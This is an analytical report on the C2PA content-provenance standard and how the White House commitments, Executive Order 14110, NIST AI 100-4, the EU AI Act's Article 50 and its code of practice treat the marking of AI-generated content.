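# C2PA in AI law and policy: the White House, NIST, the EU AI Act and California

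## What C2PA records, and how a law can rely on a technical standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes an open technical standard, also called C2PA, for attaching signed records of origin to images, video, audio and documents. These records are known publicly as Content Credentials. C2PA has become a reference point in AI law and policy mainly because it provides what governments want for AI-generated content. They want the content to carry provenance data, meaning information about where it came from and how it changed. They also want that data to be machine-readable, usable across different companies' products, and protected by a signature. C2PA is therefore relevant even to laws that never mention it. How far a law can rely on it depends on what a record proves and who controls the standard.

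### How one image gets its record

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper for developers, works through an example in which an invented product, Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5, generates a picture on 15 March 2026. The product first writes statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. A new AI-generated image needs at least an entry for the action "created", with the time, the name of the tool and a value in a field called digitalSourceType. That field is the main machine-readable sign that the content is synthetic. Its vocabulary comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), and the value for a picture made entirely by a model is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other values cover photographs enhanced with AI and composites with at least one AI-generated element.

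The product can also record the model's name, the degree of human oversight and the prompt if its maker chooses, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data. If someone later edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new record that links to the old one and lists the changes. The new record can also mark the rectangle of pixels that an AI tool altered.

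Next the product ties its statements to the file. It runs the file's bytes through a hash function such as SHA-256, which returns a short value that will differ if any of those bytes changes, and stores the value as another assertion. This assertion is called the "hard binding", and a standard record must contain exactly one. The record usually sits inside the image file, so the hash has to skip at least the record's own bytes.

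Finally, the software draws up a "claim", which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key. The key belongs to the holder of the matching certificate, which for an online generator would normally be the company, not the person who typed the prompt. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), the signer vouches for the assertions that its own software created, but not for information that a person typed in, which goes on a separate list. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest. The software should also fetch a time-stamp from an outside authority, because a manifest without one stops being valid when the certificate expires.

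A validator, such as a platform's upload system, checks the signature on the claim, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and recomputes the hash of the file. It also checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on a list that the validator trusts. Under the specification, a manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format, "valid" if it also has not changed since signing, and "trusted" if, in addition, the signer's certificate traces back to a trust list.

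### What a valid result proves

Successful validation shows who signed the manifest and that neither the manifest nor the protected part of the file has changed since. It does not show that the content, or even the manifest, is true. C2PA (2025) states in a white paper that Content Credentials make no judgement on whether provenance data is "true". If Fabrikam's software wrote the wrong source type into every file, each file would carry a false statement with a valid signature.

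*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks and AI oversight, says the C2PA signature gives assurance that the signed information is accurate, which goes further than the standard does. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that if software or hardware has weak security, someone can insert false information while a new AI image is being made, and the system will then sign it. Version 2.3 of the specification distinguishes manifests that come from low-security signers, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

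According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specification makes only two security claims: that a validator can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to certain bits of the file. The second claim doesn't cover the bits that the hash skips, which can include ordinary metadata outside the manifest, such as a camera's location data. C2PA only advises developers to cover such metadata "where possible", so its protection isn't guaranteed. This gap could matter a lot for a news photograph. It matters less for the narrower task of marking AI output, because the digitalSourceType value is inside the signed manifest. The paper's broader concern, that promotional material has led policymakers to trust C2PA signals more than they should, applies to both uses.

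A further difficulty is that a camera can truthfully sign a picture of a screen showing an AI-generated image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs pixel data at the sensor and develops the picture on Apple's servers under an Apple signature. Sony, which builds on C2PA, partly addresses this in its *Camera Authenticity Solution* by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat display.

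A validator can learn almost nothing from a file with no manifest. The file may be a genuine photograph from an older camera, the output of a generator that never adopted the standard, or an AI image that has lost its manifest. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that to deter people from removing manifests, platforms would have to treat a missing one as grounds for suspicion. That would be fair only if nearly all content, synthetic or not, carried a manifest, which is still a long way off.

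### How records get lost, and how to recover them

Anyone can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" strip the credentials. C2PA acknowledges that this happens on social media platforms, which routinely resize and compress what they display. This is the standard's main weakness for a law meant to tell viewers that an image is AI-generated, because most people will see the image after such processing.

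The usual remedy is to pair the manifest with a second signal that survives if the manifest is removed. This can be an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that carries an identifier. The company keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository, and a validator that finds the watermark uses the identifier to retrieve the copy. The signal can also be a fingerprint, a value computed from the image's appearance without adding anything to the image, which the validator compares with a database. C2PA calls both of these "soft bindings", and a credential recoverable this way a "durable" one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that the watermark holds less information than the manifest but lasts long enough to lead back to it. If the watermark and the manifest disagree, a reviewer has a concrete reason to examine the image more closely.

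Recovery gives weaker evidence than an intact manifest. The hash in the recovered manifest belongs to the original file and will not match a compressed copy, so the viewer learns where the image probably came from but cannot check it byte by byte. Fingerprints find near matches, and C2PA recommends that a person review them. Moving a watermark from one image to another is difficult but, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, possible. There is no central repository, and each operator sets its own rules on privacy and on managing its entries, so recovery works only if someone has stored the manifest and their repository still responds to queries.

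Durable provenance records can make it harder for people to stay anonymous. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) discusses a warning from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker who wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously. Her C2PA-enabled software asked for her name and email address when she installed it, and a durable record might lead back to her even if she used no AI. C2PA encourages developers to let creators control what goes into a manifest, but a legal duty to make marks durable works against that control.

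Platforms already combine the methods. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using Content Credentials together with invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools. The announcement gives no breakdown, so the figure is evidence for the combination but not much evidence of how often the manifest alone was enough.

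### Who stands behind the standard

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA on 22 February 2021. It drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, which the BBC and Microsoft backed. Its legal home is the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts standards projects. C2PA published its first full specification in January 2022. The large AI and platform companies joined later. C2PA's news archive shows Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joining the steering committee during 2024, and TikTok in July 2026. The committee had 11 members in September 2025. The new laws therefore regulate several of the companies that steer the standard.

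C2PA's membership grew from over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals in September 2025 to more than 500 members by July 2026, according to its *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). The same announcement also mentions "over 6,000 affiliates". These are probably largely the same people and organisations as the more than 6,000 members that the Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate community, reports in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, and neither figure is a count of working products.

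C2PA soft-launched a conformance programme in June 2025 to check whether products create, sign and read manifests correctly. A manufacturer signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. The programme also decides which certificate authorities get onto C2PA's trust list. It began with two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* notes. The programme gives regulators some evidence, beyond the maker's word, that a product follows the standard. But C2PA runs it, and it tests how well a product is built and secured, so it cannot show whether each statement the product later records is true.

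The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is also considering C2PA's specification, as ISO 22144. ISO's *Authenticity of Information — Content Credentials* lists it as a draft in the enquiry phase, when national members vote and comment. The draft is on a fast track, so a positive vote sends it straight to publication. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records that the association of information scientists voted "no" because of outdated references, not the design. As of December 2026, ISO does not appear to have published the standard. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Authenticity of information*, still shows only the draft of January 2025. Even so, C2PA's July white paper already calls the specification an international standard, and ISS's *Authenticity of information*, a Serbian catalogue entry for a related ISO project on PDF files, describes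 the format "as formalized in ISO 22144".

JPEG Trust, or ISO/IEC 21617, is a separate standard from a different ISO committee. JPEG lists a second edition of the standard's core part at the approval stage. Approval of that edition would not give Content Credentials an ISO standard.

### Three ways for a public text to rely on a standard

C2PA's specification suggests that regulators could use it to set standards for digital provenance. The simplest way is to name it as an example, as the US standards agency NIST does in its technical overview AI 100-4. This shows readers what the agency has in mind without requiring anyone to use it. Requiring a specific version by law would be riskier because that version could soon be outdated. Version 2.3 appeared in January 2026, and by the end of July C2PA's guidance was citing version 2.4. If the law followed each new version automatically, C2PA's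 members could change a legal duty by editing their document.

Lawmakers can also set performance criteria, such as robustness or interoperability, and let companies choose how to meet them. The EU's AI Act does this, and its code of practice fills in the criteria with two layers of marking. Under this approach, a manifest that is lost in a screenshot is unlikely to count as robust on its own, however many companies use it, so compliance may also depend on the watermark.

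The remaining option is to require any standard that fits a description, as California does when it refers to specifications from an established standards-setting body. Whether a specification qualifies then depends largely on who adopted it and how widely others use it. C2PA's membership helps it qualify, and becoming an ISO standard would help more. A design that one company controls, such as Apple's Reference Image, would be harder to fit under such wording even if its cryptography were better.

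## United States: voluntary commitments, Executive Order 14110 and NIST AI 100-4

Between 2023 and 2025, the US government dealt with AI-generated content through voluntary commitments from companies, instructions to federal agencies and a technical overview, NIST AI 100-4. None of these required private companies to use C2PA or any other provenance standard, but they set out what the government wanted such a standard to do. NIST AI 100-4 also includes a fairly critical account of C2PA.

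### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

In the fifth commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio and visual content. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The companies also promise to develop tools for checking whether their own system created a particular item, and to work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

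The text does not mention C2PA, but C2PA was already a shared framework of roughly this kind, and its manifests can carry the identifier. The White House did not define "robust", so it is unclear whether a manifest qualifies, since it is hard to forge but easily lost. The "and/or" lets a company rely on a manifest without a watermark.

The promise also excludes text, content that people can readily tell from reality, and content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, and it sets no deadline for developing one. The July version was also limited to models more powerful than any then available, which for images meant better than OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The September version instead compared each new model with the signatory's own best one, which made more sense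 for smaller companies.

An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the voluntary commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer of the ratings organisation Common Sense Media welcomed the White House's effort, but said in The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023) that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations.

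*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how well companies kept the commitments. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them on provenance. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team then settled the rest.

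Provenance scored highest of the eight commitments, averaging 92.2% against 53% overall. Much of that is an artefact of the scoring, which gave full marks to companies with no audio or visual models. The eight companies that made such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee, and all six got full marks. The other two were Apple, which scored zero but had signed only five months before the cut-off, and Stability AI, whose score works out at three points out of four.

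The scores don't quite support the conclusion that C2PA is how the companies kept their promise. Working with standards bodies was part of one indicator, so C2PA membership may have earned a point directly. A point also shows only that a company has documented a marking system, not how many of its images still carry a mark when people see them. The scores also don't measure what the White House changed, since Adobe and Microsoft had co-founded C2PA more than two years before the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months, partly to show what they did differently because they had signed.

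### What section 4.5 of the executive order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5, on synthetic content, gave tasks to federal agencies but not to companies. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines synthetic content as information, including images, video, audio and text, "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". This definition is broad enough to include content heavily edited with ordinary software.

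The order gives watermarking as its example of how to label AI output, and defines it as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove" into the output to verify its authenticity or provenance. A C2PA manifest fits this definition poorly, because anyone can remove it. It fits better under a separate heading in section 4.5, "authenticating content and tracking its provenance", which also covers content that is not synthetic.

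Section 4.5 set out four steps. The second and third deadlines ran from the completion of the previous step, so the dates below assume that each office used all the time it was allowed.

| Step | Responsible office | Latest due date | Position on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on existing and possible standards, tools and techniques | Secretary of Commerce | 26 June 2024 (240 days after the order) | Due |
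| Guidance on authenticating content and detecting synthetic content | Secretary of Commerce, with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 23 December 2024 (180 days after the report) | Due |
| Instructions to agencies on labelling and authenticating their own content | Director of OMB | 21 June 2025 (180 days after the guidance) | Not yet due |
| Consider changing federal procurement rules to reflect the guidance | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | None | No deadline |

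President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when only the first two steps had fallen due. It is not entirely clear which steps the published work was meant to fulfil. *Synthetic Content*, NIST's web page on its assignments under the order, lists the draft of AI 100-4 under the first step. It adds that NIST was contributing to a report from the Secretary of Commerce to OMB, apparently a separate document. The final AI 100-4 came out on 20 November 2024, too late for the first deadline but in time for the second. A note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*, calls it guidance, though NIST's own text presents it as an overview. Even if it counted as the second step, OMB's instructions would not have been due until 19 May 2025, after the revocation.

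The unfinished steps were the most likely to affect actual files. OMB's instructions could have led agencies to attach signed provenance data to official photographs and videos, and procurement rules could have extended similar requirements to suppliers. Neither outcome was certain, because the order did not name C2PA and told the procurement council only to "consider" a change.

### How NIST divides the techniques

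The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) sorts the techniques into two main groups: provenance data tracking, and synthetic content detection, which is used to assess whether a particular item is synthetic.

Tracking includes watermarking and metadata recording, and C2PA is a form of metadata recording. Detection can mean reading a watermark or metadata that someone added earlier, looking for traces that a generator left behind, or asking people to judge. The groups overlap because a hidden watermark is useful only if a detector can find it.

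In its section on labels, NIST AI 100-4 calls machine-readable information an "indirect disclosure" and a notice shown to people a "direct disclosure". A C2PA manifest is an indirect disclosure until a platform or viewing program displays its information to people. This distinction matters for any law meant to inform the public, because a platform can show its users none of this information even if the generator marks every image correctly.

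NIST finds problems with every technique. Researchers have proved that adding noise to an image and then cleaning it up can remove any watermark that changes the original pixels only slightly. The proof does not cover watermarks built into the whole generation process, which may be more secure, although researchers have removed some of them too. Detectors that look for traces of AI generation did badly on images from generators they had not been trained on, with one 2023 paper reporting accuracy of 61% to 70%. Both generators and detectors have changed since then, but the figure helps explain why governments were interested in recording provenance when content is created instead of guessing it later.

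NIST proposes combining techniques, such as a robust hidden watermark and signed metadata. This is close to C2PA's idea of a durable credential.

### What NIST writes about C2PA

NIST describes C2PA's signed records only briefly. It also says the specification is freely available, open-source tools support it, and C2PA was seeking standardisation through an ISO committee.

NIST AI 100-4 notes that C2PA had not yet finished its central trust list and did not specify which watermarking or fingerprinting schemes to use for linking a file to outside metadata. The evidence about C2PA's effects came mainly from a "harms modelling" exercise, in which C2PA itself assessed how its standard might hurt people, for example through loss of privacy. NIST observes that such an exercise does not measure how well a system delivers its benefits. It suggests further threat evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate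 attempts to break the system), and notes that some outside experts had raised concerns about C2PA's security and complexity.

Signed metadata in general has other limits. Cameras often work offline, so they have to store their signing keys on the device, where a thief might extract them. A freelance photographer who wants to sign under her own name needs a certificate and has to protect the key. C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only when users opt in, but a careless or malicious toolmaker can ignore the recommendation. NIST also warns that signed metadata may be incomplete or vague, since the tool or its user decides how to describe an edit and what to redact.

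In one study that NIST cites, provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media. But when the information was marked as incomplete or falsified, people trusted the content less than if they had seen no provenance information, even when the content was honest. If this holds more widely, a law that requires provenance labels on everything before the records are reliable could make genuine news less credible. NIST asks for more research, which seems right given how few studies there are.

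NIST AI 100-4 does not recommend C2PA, so a company that follows the specification cannot claim that NIST has approved its approach. A disclaimer at the front states that naming a product or organisation does not imply endorsement, and the conclusion calls the report "a resource to promote understanding". The closest thing to a recommendation is a research agenda, which includes refining, testing and standardising specifications for provenance metadata.

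Parts of the description are also out of date. The bibliography cites version 1.3 of the specification, from 2023, and the report predates C2PA's conformance programme. NIST also judged that most of the techniques might be years from widespread use on mobile devices. The Pixel 10 is a start, but it is only one phone model.

### What changed between the draft and the final version

The NIST draft of 29 April 2024 already had the basic division between tracking and detection, and the same disclaimer. Several changes made the final version more cautious. Its summary adds the warning about mobile devices and a statement that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work.

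The final version also puts slightly less emphasis on protecting creators' property and more on telling audiences where content came from. The draft listed "asserting ownership of content" among the ways transparency could reduce risk, and copyright problems among the harms of synthetic content. NIST removed both from those lists and put recording and revealing provenance first among the benefits. The new emphasis suits AI transparency laws better, although C2PA can serve either aim.

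The draft also had a table on adoption, according to which mainly well-resourced software and media organisations were using provenance tracking, for images and video. The section on harms and risks in the final version no longer includes this table. The final version adds a separate section on labels that covers research on public trust, whereas the draft mostly listed types of label. The public comment period ran until 2 June 2024, and NIST writes that the report reflects public feedback, but that statement does not link any specific change to a specific comment.

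### What outlived the order

The revocation cancelled the remaining tasks but did not withdraw the documents that agencies had already published. NIST's publication record for AI 100-4 (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), which the order had prompted, was still online in July 2026. The report remains available as a reference, but no one is required to follow it.

The voluntary commitments did not depend on the order either, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded them. The signatories intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House text does not specify whether foreign or state rules would count, so it is unclear whether the new EU and California laws have ended the promise on marking. The question may not matter much to a company that must comply with those laws anyway.

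The clearest federal support for C2PA came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which published *Content Credentials: Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era* in January 2025 with partner agencies in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The guidance encourages wide adoption of Content Credentials, including the durable kind, whereas NIST only describes C2PA. It is advisory, and because it was not one of the steps in section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110, the order's revocation did not remove its basis.

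On synthetic media, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 emphasised detection over marking. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, another law firm's summary, lists "combating synthetic media in the legal system" among its initiatives. Under the plan, NIST is to consider turning an existing programme for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. This helps courts decide whether a recording is genuine but does little to get generators to mark their output.

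The main proposal on provenance in Congress is the COPIED Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced in July 2024 and again in April 2025. It would have NIST help develop standards for provenance information, watermarking and detection, require providers of AI tools to let users attach provenance information, and prohibit people from removing that information to deceive others. The bill would create the mandate that the executive order lacked, but it does not appear to have become law as of December 2026.

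There is little evidence that guidance without a mandate changed companies' conduct. The companies with the best scores were on C2PA's steering committee, and the federal steps most likely to put marks on files never came due. The federal texts may have given later laws their vocabulary. The 2023 commitments pair an embedded identifier with a tool for checking content, and California's act does something similar. But the resemblance could equally come from a common source, such as C2PA or the companies themselves.

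The dates also make a large role for NIST less likely. The EU had finished its AI Act by June 2024 and California's governor signed the state's act that September, both before the final AI 100-4 came out, so the final report cannot have shaped the original wording of either. The April draft could in principle have reached California's legislators in time, and the final report could have influenced later amendments and codes, but showing either would require documentary evidence.

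One document's influence on another is easy to show only among the federal documents. NIST's summary repeats the order's list of topics almost word for word. It also quotes the order's definition of synthetic content, but with a small mistake, "significantly altered" instead of "significantly modified". Baker McKenzie then attributes NIST's version to the order.

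## European Union: Article 50 of the AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union legally requires companies to mark AI-generated content. This duty, in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 50 lists qualities that a marking method must have but does not name any technology. A voluntary code of practice turns those qualities into a two-layer design of signed metadata and a watermark. C2PA is the obvious choice for the first layer, but it does not help meet a separate duty to tell viewers about deepfakes.

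### One duty for providers and another for deployers

Article 50(2) applies to providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. They must ensure that the audio, images, video and text it generates are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

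Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning those who use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. They must disclose that deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered. Deepfakes are images, audio or video that resemble existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

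A C2PA manifest is relevant to the provider's duty because software can read its digitalSourceType value, which identifies a picture as AI-generated. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity, logging and fingerprints as examples of suitable techniques. A manifest is both metadata and a cryptographic method. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain that providers need not keep a full history of the content. The law therefore requires only a small part of what C2PA can record.

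The manifest does not meet the deployer's duty because people can't see it. Under the guidelines, viewers must be able to perceive a deepfake label without special tools or extra steps, and deployers cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark. If an advertising agency publishes a realistic fake video of a celebrity, it has to label the video even if the file has valid Content Credentials. A platform could read the manifest and display a label, but Article 50 does not require this of a platform that only distributes other people's content, because the European Commission does not treat it as a deployer.

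Article 50(2) also exempts AI tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. The Commission's examples of exempt changes include minor colour correction, blurring faces and translating text, but removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning requires a mark. C2PA software can record all these edits, so a company that marked a file as AI-generated whenever its manifest mentioned an AI tool would go further than the law requires.

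### How a manifest measures up to the four criteria

The European Commission defines the four criteria in its guidelines. The last column below applies them to a manifest with no watermark to back it up.

| Criterion | Meaning in the guidelines | C2PA manifest on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The provider's marks are detectable, and people can tell its AI output from other content | Good if people have a tool that reads manifests |
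| Reliability | Accurate identification under normal conditions | Good while the manifest remains in the file and its statements are true |
| Robustness | Accurate identification after common alterations and deliberate attacks | Poor, because a screenshot removes the manifest |
| Interoperability | Detection works across different companies' systems | Good, because the format is public and many companies share it |

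Providers must meet the criteria with their whole solution, not with each technique separately, so a manifest's poor robustness is acceptable if another mark makes up for it.

### The code's two layers

According to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting of the code from September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. They produced drafts in December 2025 and March 2026 and the final text on 10 June 2026.

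The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), is based on the view that no single technique currently meets all four criteria, especially for content that can spread online. Signatories therefore apply at least two layers of marking to audio, images, video and "containerised" text, such as text in a PDF or Word file.

The first layer is metadata recording whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The signatory digitally signs and time-stamps this information and protects the signing key, with an exception for settings where it cannot protect the key, such as when people run a model on their own computers. Naming the AI system and the company is encouraged but optional, although a signature will often reveal the company anyway. The White House commitments went further, as the mark was meant to identify the service or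 model.

The second layer is an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to separate from the content and is meant to survive processing that destroys metadata. The code's robustness tests include compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Metadata is still useful because any company's software can read it, whereas a watermark generally needs its own detector.

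Fingerprinting and logging are optional in the code. C2PA's "durable" credentials can use either a watermark or a fingerprint to find a lost manifest, but only a manifest with a watermark matches the two-layer design, even if the fingerprint works well.

The exceptions reduce C2PA's role in some places and increase it in others. The code treats free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, as unable to carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text under 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, doesn't need a watermark either, so a short AI-written social media post may carry no mark.

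The other exception is for AI built into a physical product that mainly gives instructions and has effective measures to keep its output inside the product. The European Commission gives car navigation as an example. One layer is enough, and if that layer is metadata, the code's robustness requirement does not apply. This is the clearest case where a manifest alone could be enough, but a format that other companies can read has little value when the output never leaves the product.

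A signatory may also depart from the two-layer rule, using another technique or just one, if it can prove to the authorities that the results are at least as good. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. A much better watermark could therefore make the metadata layer unnecessary.

The drafts already included the idea of layers. *Is it all becoming clear?*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes a draft under which signatories would put provenance information and a signature of the AI system into the metadata. The final text requires a signed statement of whether AI was involved and makes the wider provenance information optional. This change is consistent with the headline of Agence Europe's news report on the March draft, *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*, but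 the headline alone doesn't show when the change was made. The final commitments for providers do not name C2PA.

### Keeping the marks and making them detectable

A manifest can disappear when someone edits a marked picture in an AI editor and exports a new version. Under the European Commission's code, signatories preserve existing metadata marks on input as far as this is technically feasible and open standards make the marks recognisable. They also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, although providers of open-source systems need only mention this as best practice in their documentation. Signatories may not market tools for getting round the marks.

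Online platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata, so a provider can comply fully with the code even if most viewers see a copy without the manifest.

Keeping metadata can also create privacy problems. In response to the second draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for limits on personal data in provenance records. It wanted signatories to be able to remove personal information if the person concerned asked them to, or if the information was not necessary for the record. The final code discourages privacy-sensitive metadata and recommends that any that is necessary, or that a user requests, be kept separate from the AI mark. Its retention rule allows some legitimate changes to metadata but does not include the explicit exception that WITNESS proposed. The Commission's guidelines are stricter in one respect: providers should not process information about the content's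 creator for marking and detection.

Signatories must also offer a free way to detect each type of mark they use. This can be a public specification, software or an online service, with an interface suited to the people likely to see the content. For the metadata layer, C2PA's public specification and open-source tools already meet much of this requirement. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if detection is expensive to run, but they may not charge users such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or independent researchers. Where technically feasible, the results must show whether they come from metadata or a watermark.

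Watermarks are harder to check because each company can use its own. The press-standards body IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI provider's system in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must implement at least one of four solutions:

- a shared industry method for sending detection queries to the right detectors and interpreting the results
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
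- a joint detection service that any other signatory can join
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

A manifest could name the right watermark detector, but people most need the watermark when the manifest is missing. A useful pointer to the detector therefore has to work without the manifest.

### Is C2PA the only technology that fits?

IPTC quotes the code's requirement for signed, time-stamped and tamper-evident metadata and concludes that "the only technology that meets these criteria is C2PA". It also reads the code's encouragement of richer metadata as pointing to C2PA and a related set of metadata formats. IPTC is not neutral, since C2PA uses its vocabulary for the digitalSourceType field, but it knows the technology well.

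The claim overstates the code's wording. Any competent company could build a format that records whether AI made a file, signs and timestamps the record, and reveals tampering. Apple's Reference Image shows that a company can sign pictures under its own design, although it is meant for photographs, not AI output. JPEG Trust is another possible basis for a rival format. The European Commission's guidelines also let providers use one technique or several, as long as the overall solution meets the four criteria, and they list provenance methods only as something providers "may" use.

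The interoperability requirements make the claim more convincing. Signatories must adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata so that others can detect it openly, and the code states that digitally signed metadata is the only type of marking for which such standards or practices already exist. Similarly, the Commission's guidelines say that providers should rely on publicly available, industry-standard detection where it exists. Any third party should be able to implement this detection, and it should ideally run on the user's device. C2PA fits this description well, whereas a private format would not, at least until other companies adopted it.

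C2PA is therefore probably the easiest way to comply with the metadata layer, and perhaps the only practical one for a company that works across many products and platforms. But the law does not require C2PA, and using it does not guarantee compliance. For instance, a manifest could follow the C2PA format but omit the source type, which is the one statement the code requires.

### Adequacy and signatories

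The code has no special legal effect unless the EU finds it adequate. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the Commission found it adequate on 8 July 2026, as did the AI Board, which represents the member states, on 9 July. Signatories can now use the code to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU, and the authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

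Companies that don't sign the code can comply in other ways, but the European Commission expects them to show how their measures meet the law, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code's. It also warns that they may face more requests for information. The Commission maintains that the code adds no duties beyond the Act, which is legally correct, but the gap analysis makes the code's two-layer design a benchmark even for companies that haven't signed the code.

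Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 50(7) no longer lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure. The Commission therefore can't make the present code binding by approving it. Instead, it assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and may write common rules itself if it finds the code inadequate.

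The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that signatories must accept a section as a whole, so a provider cannot commit to metadata and opt out of watermarking.

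Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the provider section. Adobe, Amazon, Apple and TikTok were not on the list of signatories, although Adobe co-founded C2PA and Amazon and TikTok joined its steering committee. Their absence doesn't mean that they were breaking the law. The number of signatories also doesn't measure how many AI systems carry both layers, since model makers and companies that sell marking or detection tools can sign the provider section too.

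### Dates, enforcement and fines

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, gave providers of existing systems more time to comply. The European Union published it in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and the law firm COBALT notes that it entered into force on 27 July. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the new Article 111(4), which gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2). Providers of newer systems had to comply from 2 August. The extension did not cover deployers, who had to label deepfakes from August whichever system they used.

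Providers also don't have to mark content made before 2 August. An unmarked AI image from October 2026 could lawfully have come from an older generator, so a missing mark is weak evidence of a violation during that period.

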